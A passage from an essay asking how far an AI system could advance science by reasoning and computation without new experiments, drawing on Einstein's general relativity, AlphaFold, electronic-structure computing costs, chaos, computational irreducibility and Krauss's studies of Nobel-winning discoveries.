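The theory also implied that starlight passing the edge of the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the value calculated from Newton's theory. Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington organised measurements during the eclipse of 29 May 1919, and the results favoured Einstein. He had completed his equations three and a half years earlier, so the wait was shorter than the eight years the institute gives. The institute is right that the wait delayed little. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published the solution that describes a black hole, and in 1917 Einstein applied the theory to the whole universe. The eclipse tested a prediction that had played no part in choosing the equations, and the results persuaded people who had doubted them.

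But little depended on Einstein's theory in 1919. A physicist who believed it early risked wasting some calculations, whereas a doctor who trusts an untested theory about a drug risks harming a patient. The institute suggests that builders can sometimes prepare for both possibilities, as with navigation satellites programmed with two clocks, one using Einstein's theory and one not. This works when there is one uncertainty and both options are easy to include. A device with ten uncertainties, each with two possible designs, would need 1,024 versions to cover every combination.

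Einstein's success also depended on earlier physical work. He ran no experiments for the theory, but the figure for Mercury's orbit came from generations of astronomers with telescopes. Someone equally brilliant in 1600 would have had neither that figure nor any reason to think the speed of light was the same for everyone.

### Could an AI system repeat Einstein's step?

*Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, July 2026) compares AI's contributions to physics with the discoveries of human physicists. AI systems have made very accurate predictions, such as the shapes of folded proteins, and have found new formulas, including one for the concentration of dark matter. Shalyt and colleagues found no case in which AI had successfully introduced a new principle or mathematical framework, as Einstein did.

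They think AI can be creative, and their examples include an OpenAI model that disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős by combining techniques from two fields. In their view, the hard part is judging which new idea deserves years of work. Physicists seldom write down how they make that judgement, so AI systems have little to learn it from. Training also pushes language models towards what most experts already believe, whereas Einstein kept working on an unpopular idea for a decade.

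Zahavy goes further and argues that language models are structurally incapable of this step, which he calls abduction (inventing an explanation for a surprising fact). He thinks a model could derive general relativity if given Einstein's principles, but could not come up with those principles without a simulated world in which to act and observe. His evidence, which is mostly about how Einstein worked, shows that one great discovery did not come from fitting a large set of data, but not that a language model could never make one.

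Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a direct test, which is to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity. The reporter 张 (2026) describes two similar attempts in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*. Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it physical puzzles. When asked how light knocks electrons out of metal, it once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the quantum explanation. Most of its other answers failed. Nick Levine and colleagues trained a model on text from before 1930, but it could answer some questions about the 1950s, so its training data evidently included later material. A model restricted to old books has far less to learn from than a leading model of 2026, so its failures are weak evidence about what the best systems could do.

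Vafa and colleagues (2025) got a cleaner result with simulated planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a neural network to predict orbits, which it did almost perfectly. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied nonsensical laws of gravity, a different one for each part of the data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persisted with as many as 20 billion units of training data, and examines how the assumptions built into a network affect what it learns about the physics.

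This network had enough information to find Newton's law, which would have explained every orbit in the data with one short formula. Solomonoff induction favours that kind of explanation. The network instead found a collection of rules of thumb that predicted the orbits well enough. A better learner could have found more in the same data, so one AI system's failure to find a law doesn't show that finding it requires new experiments.

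Shalyt and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether AI systems fail to make discoveries because they reason poorly or because they lack data. Researchers could give the systems artificial worlds with hidden laws and historical tests like Hassabis's. If the systems succeeded at both but still made no comparable discovery in real physics, the obstacle might be that the remaining theories are too complicated or that nobody can test them.

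### When many theories fit the data

Particle physics may already have theories that cannot be tested. AI systems can now do much of a theorist's calculation. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished problems that each take a leading physicist about a day. *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them. It also reports that a researcher used the model to develop a new theory of quantum gravity, which would unite general relativity with quantum theory, but that no experiment or computer check can show whether the theory is right.

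Experiments struggle to separate such theories because the differences shrink at the energies that accelerators can reach. In many theories, unknown particles with a typical energy Λ change the results of collisions at a lower energy E by a fraction of roughly

(E / Λ)².

If Λ is ten times the energy of the collisions, the effect is about 1%, which a precise experiment might detect. But physicists expect quantum gravity to become strong at an energy about 10¹⁵ times higher than that of the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator. If Λ is that high, the effect on the collider's collisions would be around one part in 10³⁰. Two theories that differ only in this effect predict practically the same results for every collision so far.

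Better analysis can still find effects that people have missed. CERN, which runs the collider, plans a large AI model trained on physical data. *CERN unveils plans for AI foundation model to tackle particle physics* (Duncombe, 2026) describes it as "high-risk, high-gain". Such a model might find a faint pattern in data from old collisions, but it cannot recover an effect far smaller than the noise in the measurements.

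Theorists can also reject a theory if it contradicts itself or conflicts with something physicists already know. If only one theory of quantum gravity passes both tests, a sufficiently good thinker might find it without a new accelerator, but nobody knows whether only one does. If more than one passes, the natural guess may be wrong, as it was when astronomers proposed the planet Vulcan.

### Watching and intervening

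Some questions stay open even with unlimited observations of the kind already collected. Suppose patients with more of a certain protein in their blood also have worse inflammation. The protein may cause the inflammation, or the inflammation may raise the protein level. A drug that lowers the protein would reduce the inflammation in the first case but not in the second.

To see why watching may not settle this, measure both quantities so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If X causes Y, the model might be

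Y = 0.6X + noise,

where the noise is independent of X and follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with variance 0.64. If Y causes X, the model might be

X = 0.6Y + noise,

with the same kind of noise, now independent of Y. In both models the cause also follows a normal distribution. Both then give X and Y the same averages, the same variances and a correlation of 0.6. Those numbers completely determine a joint normal distribution, so the two models assign exactly the same probability to every possible set of observations. A billion more patients would not change the odds between them.

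Researchers can distinguish the two models by intervening. If they only observe people with X = 2, both models predict that Y will average 1.2. If they set X to 2 themselves, the first model still predicts 1.2, but the second predicts 0, because in that model X is an effect of Y, and changing an effect does not change its cause.

Extra assumptions can sometimes replace an intervention in determining which of two variables causes the other. If the relationship is linear but the noise does not follow a normal distribution, the two causal directions usually leave different patterns in the data, so a statistician can tell them apart. Timing may also help, since a cause cannot follow its effect. But a reasoner has to get these assumptions from somewhere, and if they are wrong, its conclusion may be too.

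Existing data can answer a causal question when someone, or some accident, has already made the right change. Doctors may have given some patients a drug that changes the protein, or a hospital may have handed out a scarce treatment by lottery. An AI system that reads millions of medical papers could find such cases where no human had looked for them.

### How many tests does a question need?

Even when new tests are necessary, a good reasoner can reduce the number by choosing them well. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 equally likely hypotheses is true. Someone who tests them one at a time will need about 512 tests on average. A better approach is to choose each test so that it would give "yes" if the truth lies in one half of the remaining hypotheses and "no" if it lies in the other. If the tests are never wrong, the first result leaves 512 hypotheses, the second leaves 256, and the tenth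 leaves only the true one, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Each result supplies one bit of information, the most that a yes-or-no test can supply on average.

Real tests make mistakes. If each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, coding theory gives the most information a test can supply as

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

For p = 0.1 this is 0.531 bits, so finding one hypothesis among 1,024 takes about 10 / 0.531 ≈ 19 tests on average.

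| Wrong answers | Bits per test | Tests needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.919 | 11 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 19 |
| 25% | 0.189 | 53 |
| 40% | 0.029 | 344 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

The figures for unreliable tests are close to the minimum number needed for a result that is almost certainly right. A practical method needs a few more tests, and a carelessly designed one needs many more. For example, a researcher whose tests are wrong 10% of the time could ask each of the original ten questions three times and take the majority answer. This would take 30 tests and still give the wrong hypothesis about a quarter of the time.

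Thinking beforehand can reduce the number of tests needed. If a reasoner can show from existing data that only 32 of the 1,024 hypotheses are possible, five perfect tests are enough. A strong suspicion also helps: if one hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true and the others share the rest equally, a tester who checks the favourite first needs about six tests on average instead of ten. A richer measurement can also replace several yes-or-no tests. A single reading with 1,024 clearly different possible results could identify the right hypothesis, if each hypothesis predicted a different result. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects a fast thinker to combine many tests into one complicated experiment and then untangle the results.

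Whether the tests can run at the same time depends on what each one requires. Researchers could number the hypotheses from 0 to 1,023 and write each number as ten binary digits. If each test can determine a different digit of the true hypothesis's number, all ten can start together. Errors do little to prevent this, because researchers can also plan the extra tests in advance.

Researchers often cannot choose the next test until the previous one has finished. With spare laboratories, they can run the first test alongside both of the tests that might follow it, and ignore the one they do not need. Covering all ten stages of a sequence at once would take 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 tests. Two rounds of five stages would take 31 tests each, or 62 in total. More laboratories can therefore save time, but each extra stage covered in advance roughly doubles the number of tests.

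That option disappears when a test needs something physical that the previous test produced. A biologist who wants to study the grandchildren of a mouse has to wait for its children to grow up. Knowing in advance which mice to breed would avoid wasted litters, but the biologist would still have to wait two generations.

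## Can calculation and simulation replace experiments?

Physicists already know the laws that govern the electrons and atoms in all everyday matter, including mice. Some people therefore object that science does not have to wait for experiments. In their view, an experiment only saves computing, because a big enough computer could calculate the result from these laws. For example, it could calculate what a mouse's grandchildren would be like, so a biologist would not have to breed any mice.

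Even if the objection is right in principle, replacing experiments with calculation might take more computing than anyone will ever have. titotal, who made the argument about the falling apple, gives an example from computational physics. Every crystal has a band gap, a range of energies that none of its electrons can have, which determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. titotal asks how long a computer would take to predict the band gap of an unfamiliar crystal to within 1%, given only its atoms and their arrangement.

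### Too many electrons

In principle, the answer follows from Schrödinger's equation alone. Its solution is a wavefunction, which gives a number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons. Because electrons repel each other, the position of each one affects all the rest, so a computer cannot deal with them one at a time.

Suppose a computer divides space into a grid with 10 points in each direction, or 1,000 points in all. One electron needs 1,000 numbers, one for each point where it could be. Two electrons need 1,000 × 1,000, because any position of one can go with any position of the other. With K points in each direction and N electrons, the total is

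K³ᴺ.

One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Even this coarse grid would need 10⁸⁴ numbers to describe them, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Electrons are interchangeable, so many of these numbers are repeats, but the rest would still be far too many to store.

### What approximations give up

The most popular way around this is density functional theory (DFT), which replaces the wavefunction with the density of electrons at each point. The same grid then needs only 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. DFT is exact in principle, but nobody knows the exact form of one term in its energy formula, which covers the subtler ways electrons avoid each other, so physicists have to approximate it.

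The simplest approximation, called LDA, treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform cloud with the same density. It typically underestimates band gaps by about half. A more accurate method, GW, starts from a DFT result and calculates how the other electrons rearrange when one enters or leaves the crystal.

The computing time for standard LDA grows as N³, and for standard GW as N⁴, where N is the number of electrons. titotal assumes that LDA takes a minute for 100 electrons on a computer with 128 processor cores, and ignores all other differences between the methods.

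| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 16 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

Even GW does not come close to guaranteeing 1% accuracy. titotal cites results from 2006 in which a thorough GW calculation was off by 8% for the band gap of diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. In *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory*, Großmann, Thieme and colleagues (2025) compared calculated and measured band gaps on a much larger scale, using several million processor hours. On the 94 crystals for which they had results from every method, the most advanced version of GW was off by 0.29 electronvolts on average, and one of the best DFT methods by 0.58. An error of 0.3 electronvolts could mean predicting orange-red light from an LED that actually emits green.

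Some of the disagreements came from the measurements. Experimenters had reported a band gap of 5.5 electronvolts for beryllium selenide, but GW gave 3.98. A separate X-ray study had found 3.8, and Großmann and colleagues concluded that the 5.5 referred to a different energy gap in the same crystal. A calculation can also agree with experiment by luck. Their result for diamond was close to the measured value only because two errors nearly cancelled. The calculation left out atomic vibrations, which shrink the gap, but another error made the calculated gap too small.

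Calculating a band gap is most useful for crystals that nobody has made yet, because the gap is fairly easy to measure once someone has made the crystal.

### Faster algorithms and learned shortcuts

The times in titotal's table depend on the algorithm as well as the physics. *Low-scaling GW calculations of quasi-particle energies for extended systems* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of GW whose computing time grows more slowly with system size, and which already saves time for systems of fewer than 100 atoms. *StochasticGW-GPU* (Thomas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses random mixtures of electron states instead of every state, much as a pollster interviews a sample of voters, so computing time grows only slightly faster than the number of electrons. Using about 1,000 graphics chips, the team calculated energy levels in a silicon cluster with 35,144 electrons in minutes.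 By titotal's N⁴ rule, the calculation would take about 2.9 million years on 128 processor cores, a far bigger difference than the extra hardware can explain.

Machine learning has made such calculations faster still. In *mlGW*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict the correction that GW would make to a DFT energy. On crystals, its predictions differed from GW results by 0.0126 electronvolts on average. This network and another that replaces the DFT step together handled a silicon cluster of 30,115 atoms in about 20,000 core-hours, or less than a week on 128 cores. By titotal's rule, LDA alone would have taken about 2,500 years.

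But the figure of 0.0126 measures how closely the network matches GW, not how closely it matches experiments. In Großmann's comparison, a similarly simple version of GW differed from measured band gaps by an average of 0.54 electronvolts, more than 40 times as much. The network was also less accurate on defects. To predict energy levels around a nitrogen atom next to a missing carbon atom in a diamond crystal, the researchers had to add seven structures with defects to its training data, and the average error was still 0.14 electronvolts.

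titotal expected learned methods to inherit the errors of the DFT calculations used to train them, but thought that a better version of DFT's unknown term might improve accuracy. Microsoft researchers have since trained a network called Skala to supply that term. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, used about 400,000 differences in energy, most of them from calculations far more accurate and expensive than DFT. Skala's average error on a broad set of chemical tests was 2.8 kilocalories per mole, compared with 3.2 for the best of the costlier DFT methods they tested. Chemists aim for an error below 1, because an error of 1 in the energy barrier to a reaction changes its predicted speed about fivefold at room temperature. Skala already reaches that level for the energy needed to pull many small molecules apart into atoms. However,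 its developers trained it to predict the energies of molecules, not band gaps.

A neural network can also represent the wavefunction, which avoids storing 10⁸⁴ numbers. Training it requires no experimental data, because no trial wavefunction can have an energy below the true lowest energy, so a lower energy is always a more accurate one. Training can therefore rely on the Schrödinger equation alone, much as AlphaGo Zero relied on the rules of Go. *Neural Scaling Laws Surpass Chemical Accuracy for the Many-Electron Schrödinger Equation* (Jiang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy improved steadily as networks grew, with errors below a quarter of a kilocalorie per mole for a range of realistic molecules. For energies like these, the objection is largely right, and computing can replace measurement.

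Chemists have also used ordinary computers to solve problems that seemed to need quantum ones. A standard example is modelling the FeMo-cofactor, a cluster of metal and sulphur atoms that bacteria use to turn nitrogen into ammonia. *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (2026) uses extrapolation to calculate the model's lowest energy, with an estimated error within one kilocalorie per mole. In *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026) compared costs for seven chemical systems, assuming that a quantum computer could be hired for $7,000 an hour. Ordinary computers were cheaper for six of them. For the FeMo-cofactor, which type of computer was cheaper depended on the method used on the ordinary one.

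titotal is right that mathematics must limit how accurate a calculation can be in a given time. But nobody knows where that limit lies for most problems, and the methods of a particular year are a poor guide to it.

### AlphaFold

The strongest counterexample to titotal's argument comes from biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. A computer that simulates the folding directly has to follow the atoms in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second, so simulating a protein that folds in a thousandth of a second takes about a trillion steps. Someone could once have argued from these numbers that no practical computer would ever predict the shapes of most proteins.

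In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins, with accuracy close to that of experiments for most of the proteins in an international contest. Its neural network predicts the final shape from patterns in known proteins, without simulating the folding. According to *OpenProteinSet*, it uses the structures of similar proteins and compares the amino-acid sequences of related proteins from many species. If two amino acids touch when a protein folds, a mutation in one may do less harm when the other changes to match. Positions that tend to change together are therefore probably close to each other in the folded protein.

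Such a shortcut exists partly because natural selection favours amino-acid chains that fold reliably. The shapes of proteins in living things may therefore be much easier to predict than those of most chains a chemist could make. A problem that is impossibly hard in general can still be manageable in the cases people care about.

AlphaFold also needed a lot of earlier experimental work, because knowing the laws of quantum mechanics would not have given it the protein structures it learned from. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* explains that the network learned to predict the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where biologists have deposited measured structures since 1971. According to *Structural biology*, the archive held more than 170,000 structures when DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2.

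Those measurements made it possible to predict the structures of far more proteins than people had measured. In 2021 the archive covered about 55,000 distinct proteins, while biologists knew the sequences of almost 220 million, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*. By September 2026, Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offered more than 260 million predicted structures, over 4,000 for every protein measured by 2021.

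AlphaFold has also made new measurements easier. When X-rays scatter from a protein crystal, detectors record the brightness of the scattered waves but not how their peaks line up. Researchers need both to reconstruct the shape, and a good guess at the shape supplies the missing part. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases where AlphaFold's prediction worked as this guess after every similar structure in the archive had failed. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) concludes that predictions speed up the measurement of structures but do not replace it.

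### What AlphaFold's successors get right and wrong

Randolph writes in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that AlphaFold had largely accomplished its original task by August 2026. Researchers are now working on harder questions, such as how proteins fit together. At the contest in Rome in November 2026, a Chinese team took several first places, including one for groups of proteins that join together. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that the team's software ran several prediction programs side by side and chose the best of their results.

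Drug designers also want to know where a small molecule will attach to a protein and how strongly. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, announced a system that predicts both. On combinations of proteins and small molecules that differ greatly from its training data, it is twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap*.

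This kind of software is still weakest on unfamiliar cases. *Pearl* (2025) examines mistakes by two programs that predict where drug molecules attach to proteins. Both put a molecule that blocks a COVID-19 virus enzyme into the wrong pocket on the enzyme's surface, one that was occupied more often in the training data. Many predictions that count as accurate also miss contacts between the molecule and the protein that affect how well a drug works.

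Some proteins switch between two shapes, and prediction programs often find only one. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) describes a test of AlphaFold-based methods on 92 such proteins. The training data included the second shape of each protein, yet the methods found it for only 35%, even after producing about 300,000 structures. They succeeded on one of seven other proteins whose second shape was not in the training data.

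Good scores for predicting how strongly a drug attaches to its target protein can be misleading too. According to *MIRAGE* (2026), programs given only the drug molecule, or only the protein, can do about as well as programs given both. Programs given only one cannot work out how the two fit together, so they must be relying on other patterns in the data, which may not hold for a new family of proteins.

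Isomorphic's results suggest that better learning methods may reduce these errors. But when a protein is unlike any measured before, researchers still need an experiment to check the prediction.

### Why chaos limits forecasts

A computer with perfect software still needs data on the starting state of whatever it simulates. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a weather simulation from a printout that gave one value as 0.506 instead of 0.506127. The new run soon looked nothing like the old one.

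In a chaotic system like this, small errors grow exponentially. If the error doubles every T days and starts at size e, a forecast stays within an acceptable error E for about

t = T × log₂(E / e) days.

Making the starting measurement 1,000 times more precise extends the useful forecast by only about ten doubling times of the error, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the error doubles once a day, that is about ten days, and another ten would require a measurement a million times as precise as the original. Improving a measurement from the nearest millimetre to the width of an atom, a factor of about ten million, would add only about 23 days.

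More intelligence cannot remove this limit, although it may help design better instruments and use their data well. But many goals do not require a long forecast. A cyclist stays upright by correcting each wobble as it happens, and a machine can likewise control some chaotic systems if it can measure them often and act quickly. Averages may also stay predictable after the details no longer are. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

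### Computational irreducibility

A system can be hard to predict even when someone knows its rules and starting state exactly. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram argues that for some systems, no method is faster than working through every step. He calls this computational irreducibility. He reasons that natural processes are computations and that most complicated ones are equally sophisticated, so a person or an AI system cannot in general predict their outcomes in fewer steps.

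One of Wolfram's examples is rule 30, a cellular automaton in which each row of black and white cells determines the row below. A cell in the new row is black if either the cell above and to the left is black or at least one of the cells directly above and above to the right is black, but not both. From a single black cell, this simple rule produces a complicated pattern that he had not expected. If the rule is irreducible, the only way to find the colour of a cell in the millionth row is to work out the rows above it.

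Wolfram also tested whether a neural network could find shortcuts in a cellular automaton. He trained it on 32 million examples, then showed it the top half of new patterns and had it predict the rest. It predicted the simple parts well but usually got the complicated parts only roughly right. This is weak evidence that no shortcut exists, because the network had only about 800,000 parameters and a better one might have found more. Wolfram claims as a general principle that most complicated processes are equally sophisticated, but he has not proved this for each system in nature.

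A simulation of an irreducible process can still run faster than the process itself. A computer can follow the planets step by step through a million years of orbits in far less than a million years. Molecules are much harder to simulate because every instant of their motion takes an enormous number of calculations.

Wolfram also holds that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", features that someone can predict without following every step. No one can track each molecule in a balloon, for example, but a short formula gives the pressure of the gas from its temperature, volume and number of molecules. He sees science as mostly a search for such pockets. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, he suggests that a bigger brain might be able to use more of them at once. So his argument implies that a superintelligence could not predict everything,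 but it might still predict much that people cannot.

### Facts that the laws leave out

The laws of physics describe how things change but not what is there to begin with. titotal points out that the band gap of a piece of silicon depends on its temperature, the pressure on it and any impurities it contains. A perfect solution of Schrödinger's equation for pure silicon would not reveal the impurities in a particular piece. Großmann and colleagues mention a copper oxide whose absorption of light depends strongly on how the experimenters prepared and heated the sample.

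Living things contain far more of these facts. The roughly three billion letters of a human genome result from a particular history of mutations and survival, so nobody could deduce them from the laws of physics without looking at a person. A patient's response to a drug may also depend on liver function, other medicines and past infections, all of which can differ between two patients with the same disease.

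Even when a simulation could replace an experiment, someone may still have to take measurements to supply missing facts before it can start. Some of these measurements are quick. A laboratory can sequence a genome in a day or so, and a blood test can take minutes. But doctors cannot map every connection in a living patient's brain, because that currently requires cutting the brain into thin slices.

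### Replacing tests and sorting candidates

A simulation can replace a test when its likely error is smaller than the error the user can accept. Calculations of the energies of small molecules often meet this standard. AlphaFold's predictions for ordinary proteins do too, at least for a biologist who only needs to know which part of a protein to study. The same prediction may be too rough for designing a drug, where a slightly misplaced atom can matter. The acceptable error also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which is why robots can practise in approximate simulations and correct themselves on real objects.

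Less accurate simulations can still help by screening candidates. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 possible materials would work, and that a simulation keeps 90% of the good ones but wrongly passes 10% of the bad ones. That leaves 90 good materials and 990 bad ones, so a laboratory would need about 12 tests for each success, compared with 100 if it picked materials at random. If the simulation wrongly passed only 1% of the bad ones, 99 would remain, and the laboratory would need about two tests for each success.

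Sorting saves a great deal of work, but less time when the laboratory can test many materials at once. If each test takes a month and the laboratory has enough equipment to run them all together, 12 tests take no longer than two. A better simulation saves months only if the laboratory has to test in batches or the simulation removes a whole round of testing.

Simulation fails when nobody has measured the quantities it depends on, when chaos magnifies small errors until the results are useless, or when a trained model is applied to cases too different from its training data. Medicine can involve all three. A calculation may show that a molecule should attach to the right protein, but whether the molecule helps patients also depends on the rest of the body, so drug developers still need trials.

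## How much of past science depended on experiments and instruments?

Past discoveries give a rough idea of how far people can get by thinking and calculating without new experiments. Einstein ran no experiments for general relativity, but his case might be an exception. Alexander Krauss, who studies science itself at the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, has tried to find out by counting cases.

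### How Krauss counted discoveries

*Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024) examined 761 major discoveries. Of these, 533 won Nobel Prizes between 1901 and 2022, and the other 228 came from seven books that list the 100 greatest scientists across all fields and periods. Krauss used the main publication announcing each discovery to record whether the work included collecting observations, running an experiment or testing a hypothesis, three activities that textbooks often present together as "the scientific method".

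Among the discoveries made since 1900, 23% used no experiment, 17% tested no hypothesis and 6% used no observation. In total, 25% lacked at least one of the three, so at least 15% had neither an experiment nor a hypothesis test. Roger Penrose's 1965 proof about black holes used mathematics alone. The astronomers who discovered pulsars observed them with a telescope but ran no experiment.

The results differ a lot between fields. About half of the Nobel-winning discoveries in astronomy, and about half in economics and the social sciences, lacked at least one of the three activities, compared with a quarter in physics. Krauss's figures imply roughly one in ten for chemistry and for biology and medicine. So discoverers relied on experiments most consistently in chemistry, biology and medicine, the fields where people hope AI will cure diseases.

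Krauss also found that every Nobel-winning discovery used "sophisticated methods or instruments", meaning tools that extend people's senses or their thinking. The most common include X-ray equipment, centrifuges and particle accelerators, but also mathematics and statistics. Statistical methods alone contributed to 62% of all the discoveries. Penrose's proof counts because it used advanced mathematics, which needs almost no equipment, so the finding doesn't mean that every discovery needed a physical instrument. The category is so wide that it is hard to imagine a modern discovery outside it.

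### Doing without experiments

Krauss was asking whether scientists really follow the textbook method, which philosophers already had doubts about, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Method*. The 23% figure is poor evidence on a different question, whether thinking can replace contact with the world. Krauss classes the discovery of DNA's double helix as made without an experiment, because Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images count as observation. But Franklin and her student Raymond Gosling had to prepare DNA fibres and expose them to X-rays, and what they learned came from the DNA, not from reasoning.

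A better figure is the share of discoveries that used neither observation nor experiment, which was 6% of all 761 discoveries and 5% of the Nobel-winning ones. Some discoveries in this group still relied on other people's measurements. For example, Einstein's 1905 explanation of how light knocks electrons out of metal drew on results Philipp Lenard published in 1902.

The choice of discoveries may also make science look more dependent on experiments than it is. Prize committees favour confirmed results, and Scientific American's *Hidden Patterns Show Nobel Prize Science Trends* reports an average of 20 years between the earliest work honoured and the award. Penrose waited 55 years for his prize, which he shared in 2020 with two astronomers who had tracked stars around a huge unseen mass at the centre of our galaxy. A correct theory that nobody has been able to test would probably be missing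 from Krauss's list.

Krauss's data also leave out promising theories that failed. *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts* reports that scientists later abandoned only 1% of the discoveries in its list, but a list drawn from prizes and recent books would give a low figure however many promising theories had failed. To know how far we can trust reasoning without a test, we would need to know how many theories once looked as good as Einstein's and turned out to be false.

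The use of an experiment also doesn't show that the discovery needed it, or that the experiment took up most of the time. Suppose one team was confused for ten years and then ran a one-week experiment, while another knew exactly what to look for and waited ten years for a telescope. Both teams would get the same code, even though better thinking could have saved the first almost a decade and the second almost nothing.

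### New tools and lucky accidents

*Discovery tools* (Krauss, 2026) counts 149 of the 533 Nobel-winning discoveries, or 28%, as new methods or tools themselves. According to a summary of Krauss's research by the jobs site AcademicJobs, in another 25% the discoverers invented a tool and then used it, and in 47% they used one that someone else had invented.

In *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (2026), Krauss puts the average gap between a new tool and the discovery it made possible at 30 years in the 1800s, 21 in the first half of the 1900s, 10 in the second half and 6 most recently. If these figures are right, even the best thinker, making each discovery the day its tool appeared, would have been on average 30 years ahead of other people in the 1800s and only about six years ahead recently. To get further ahead, they would have had to invent the tools sooner.

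The length of the gap between a tool's arrival and a discovery depends on which tool is counted. Most discoveries use several, and the newest will look like the trigger even if the discoverer could have made the discovery with an older one.

Krauss's 2026 study *Predictable serendipity* found reports of a lucky moment in about one in six major discoveries. Krauss argues that new tools explain most of these accidents, because anyone with the tool could have made the same observation. For instance, an improved microscope revealed cells, and a new spectrograph revealed the first planet outside our solar system. Thinking harder beforehand is unlikely to have led anyone to an effect that nobody was looking for.

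Another of Krauss's examples is less convincing. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 with a discharge tube, a glass tube that carries an electric current through thin gas. Physicists had already used such tubes for decades, and in 1890 two men in Philadelphia accidentally made an X-ray picture without realising what it was. The discovery required the tube, but for at least five years people had the tool and did not notice the X-rays it produced.

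Others have also concluded that tools matter more than ideas. The blog post *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions* quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who counted about twenty revolutions driven by tools in the past 500 years and only six major ones driven by concepts, though his count depends on his own judgement of what a revolution is. In *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026) analyse over 3 million articles published between 1980 and 2019, and argue that the usual account of scientific progress, as an interplay of theories and experimental findings, underplays the methods behind both.

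### Waiting for the Higgs boson

Physicists predicted the Higgs boson decades before they had a machine that could detect it. In 1964 Peter Higgs and, separately, Robert Brout and François Englert proposed a field that gives other particles their mass. The field implied a new particle, but physicists could not calculate its mass from the theory. Physicists at CERN detected the particle in 2012.

An earlier collider at CERN almost had enough energy to make a Higgs boson. It smashed electrons into their antiparticles until 2000 and reached 209 billion electronvolts. It would have had to produce the Higgs together with another particle, the Z boson, which takes about 125 + 91 = 216 billion electronvolts. The machine fell short by about 3%, though nobody could know that at the time. In 1993 the US Congress had cancelled a much larger collider in Texas that might have found the particle years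 earlier, so part of the delay came from decisions about money. *Serendipity Revisited* (2026), a blog post about Krauss's research, raises the broader concern that if discoveries depend on tools, whoever pays for the tools helps decide what people find out.

Better analysis could have saved some time once the new collider was running. Suppose that it has produced S events from Higgs bosons among B similar-looking events from other processes. The number of other events varies randomly by about √B, so the strength of the evidence is roughly

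S / √B.

Particle physicists normally want a signal's strength, the number of Higgs events divided by the square root of the number of other events, to reach 5 before they announce a discovery. With 100 Higgs events among 1,600 others, the strength is 100/40 = 2.5. Four times as many collisions would give 400/80 = 5. If a better analysis removed half of the other events without losing any Higgs events, twice as many collisions would be enough, since 200/√1,600 is also 5. But CERN's physicists needed only about two years of high-energy collisions to find the particle, so even a perfect analysis would have saved less than two of the 48 years between its prediction and its discovery.

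Gravitational waves took even longer to detect. Einstein predicted them in 1916, and physicists observed them in 2015 with LIGO, a pair of detectors thousands of kilometres apart. According to Krauss, LIGO had to measure a change in distance of one ten-thousandth the width of a proton, and no earlier instrument was sensitive enough.

Higgs and Englert received the Nobel Prize in 2013, a year after experiments detected the Higgs boson. Krauss classifies a discovery by its original publication, so their theory would count as one made without an experiment. That accurately describes how they thought of it, but leaves out the experiments that showed it was true.

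### Could CRISPR have come earlier?

Amodei offers CRISPR as an example of the opposite kind. National Geographic's *The biggest scientific breakthroughs of the last 25 years* explains that some bacteria store pieces of DNA from viruses that have attacked them and use these pieces to resist later attacks. The bacteria copy each piece into a guide molecule, which leads a cutting protein to any matching DNA. Biologists can make the protein cut a chosen gene by supplying a different guide. Amodei writes that people had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

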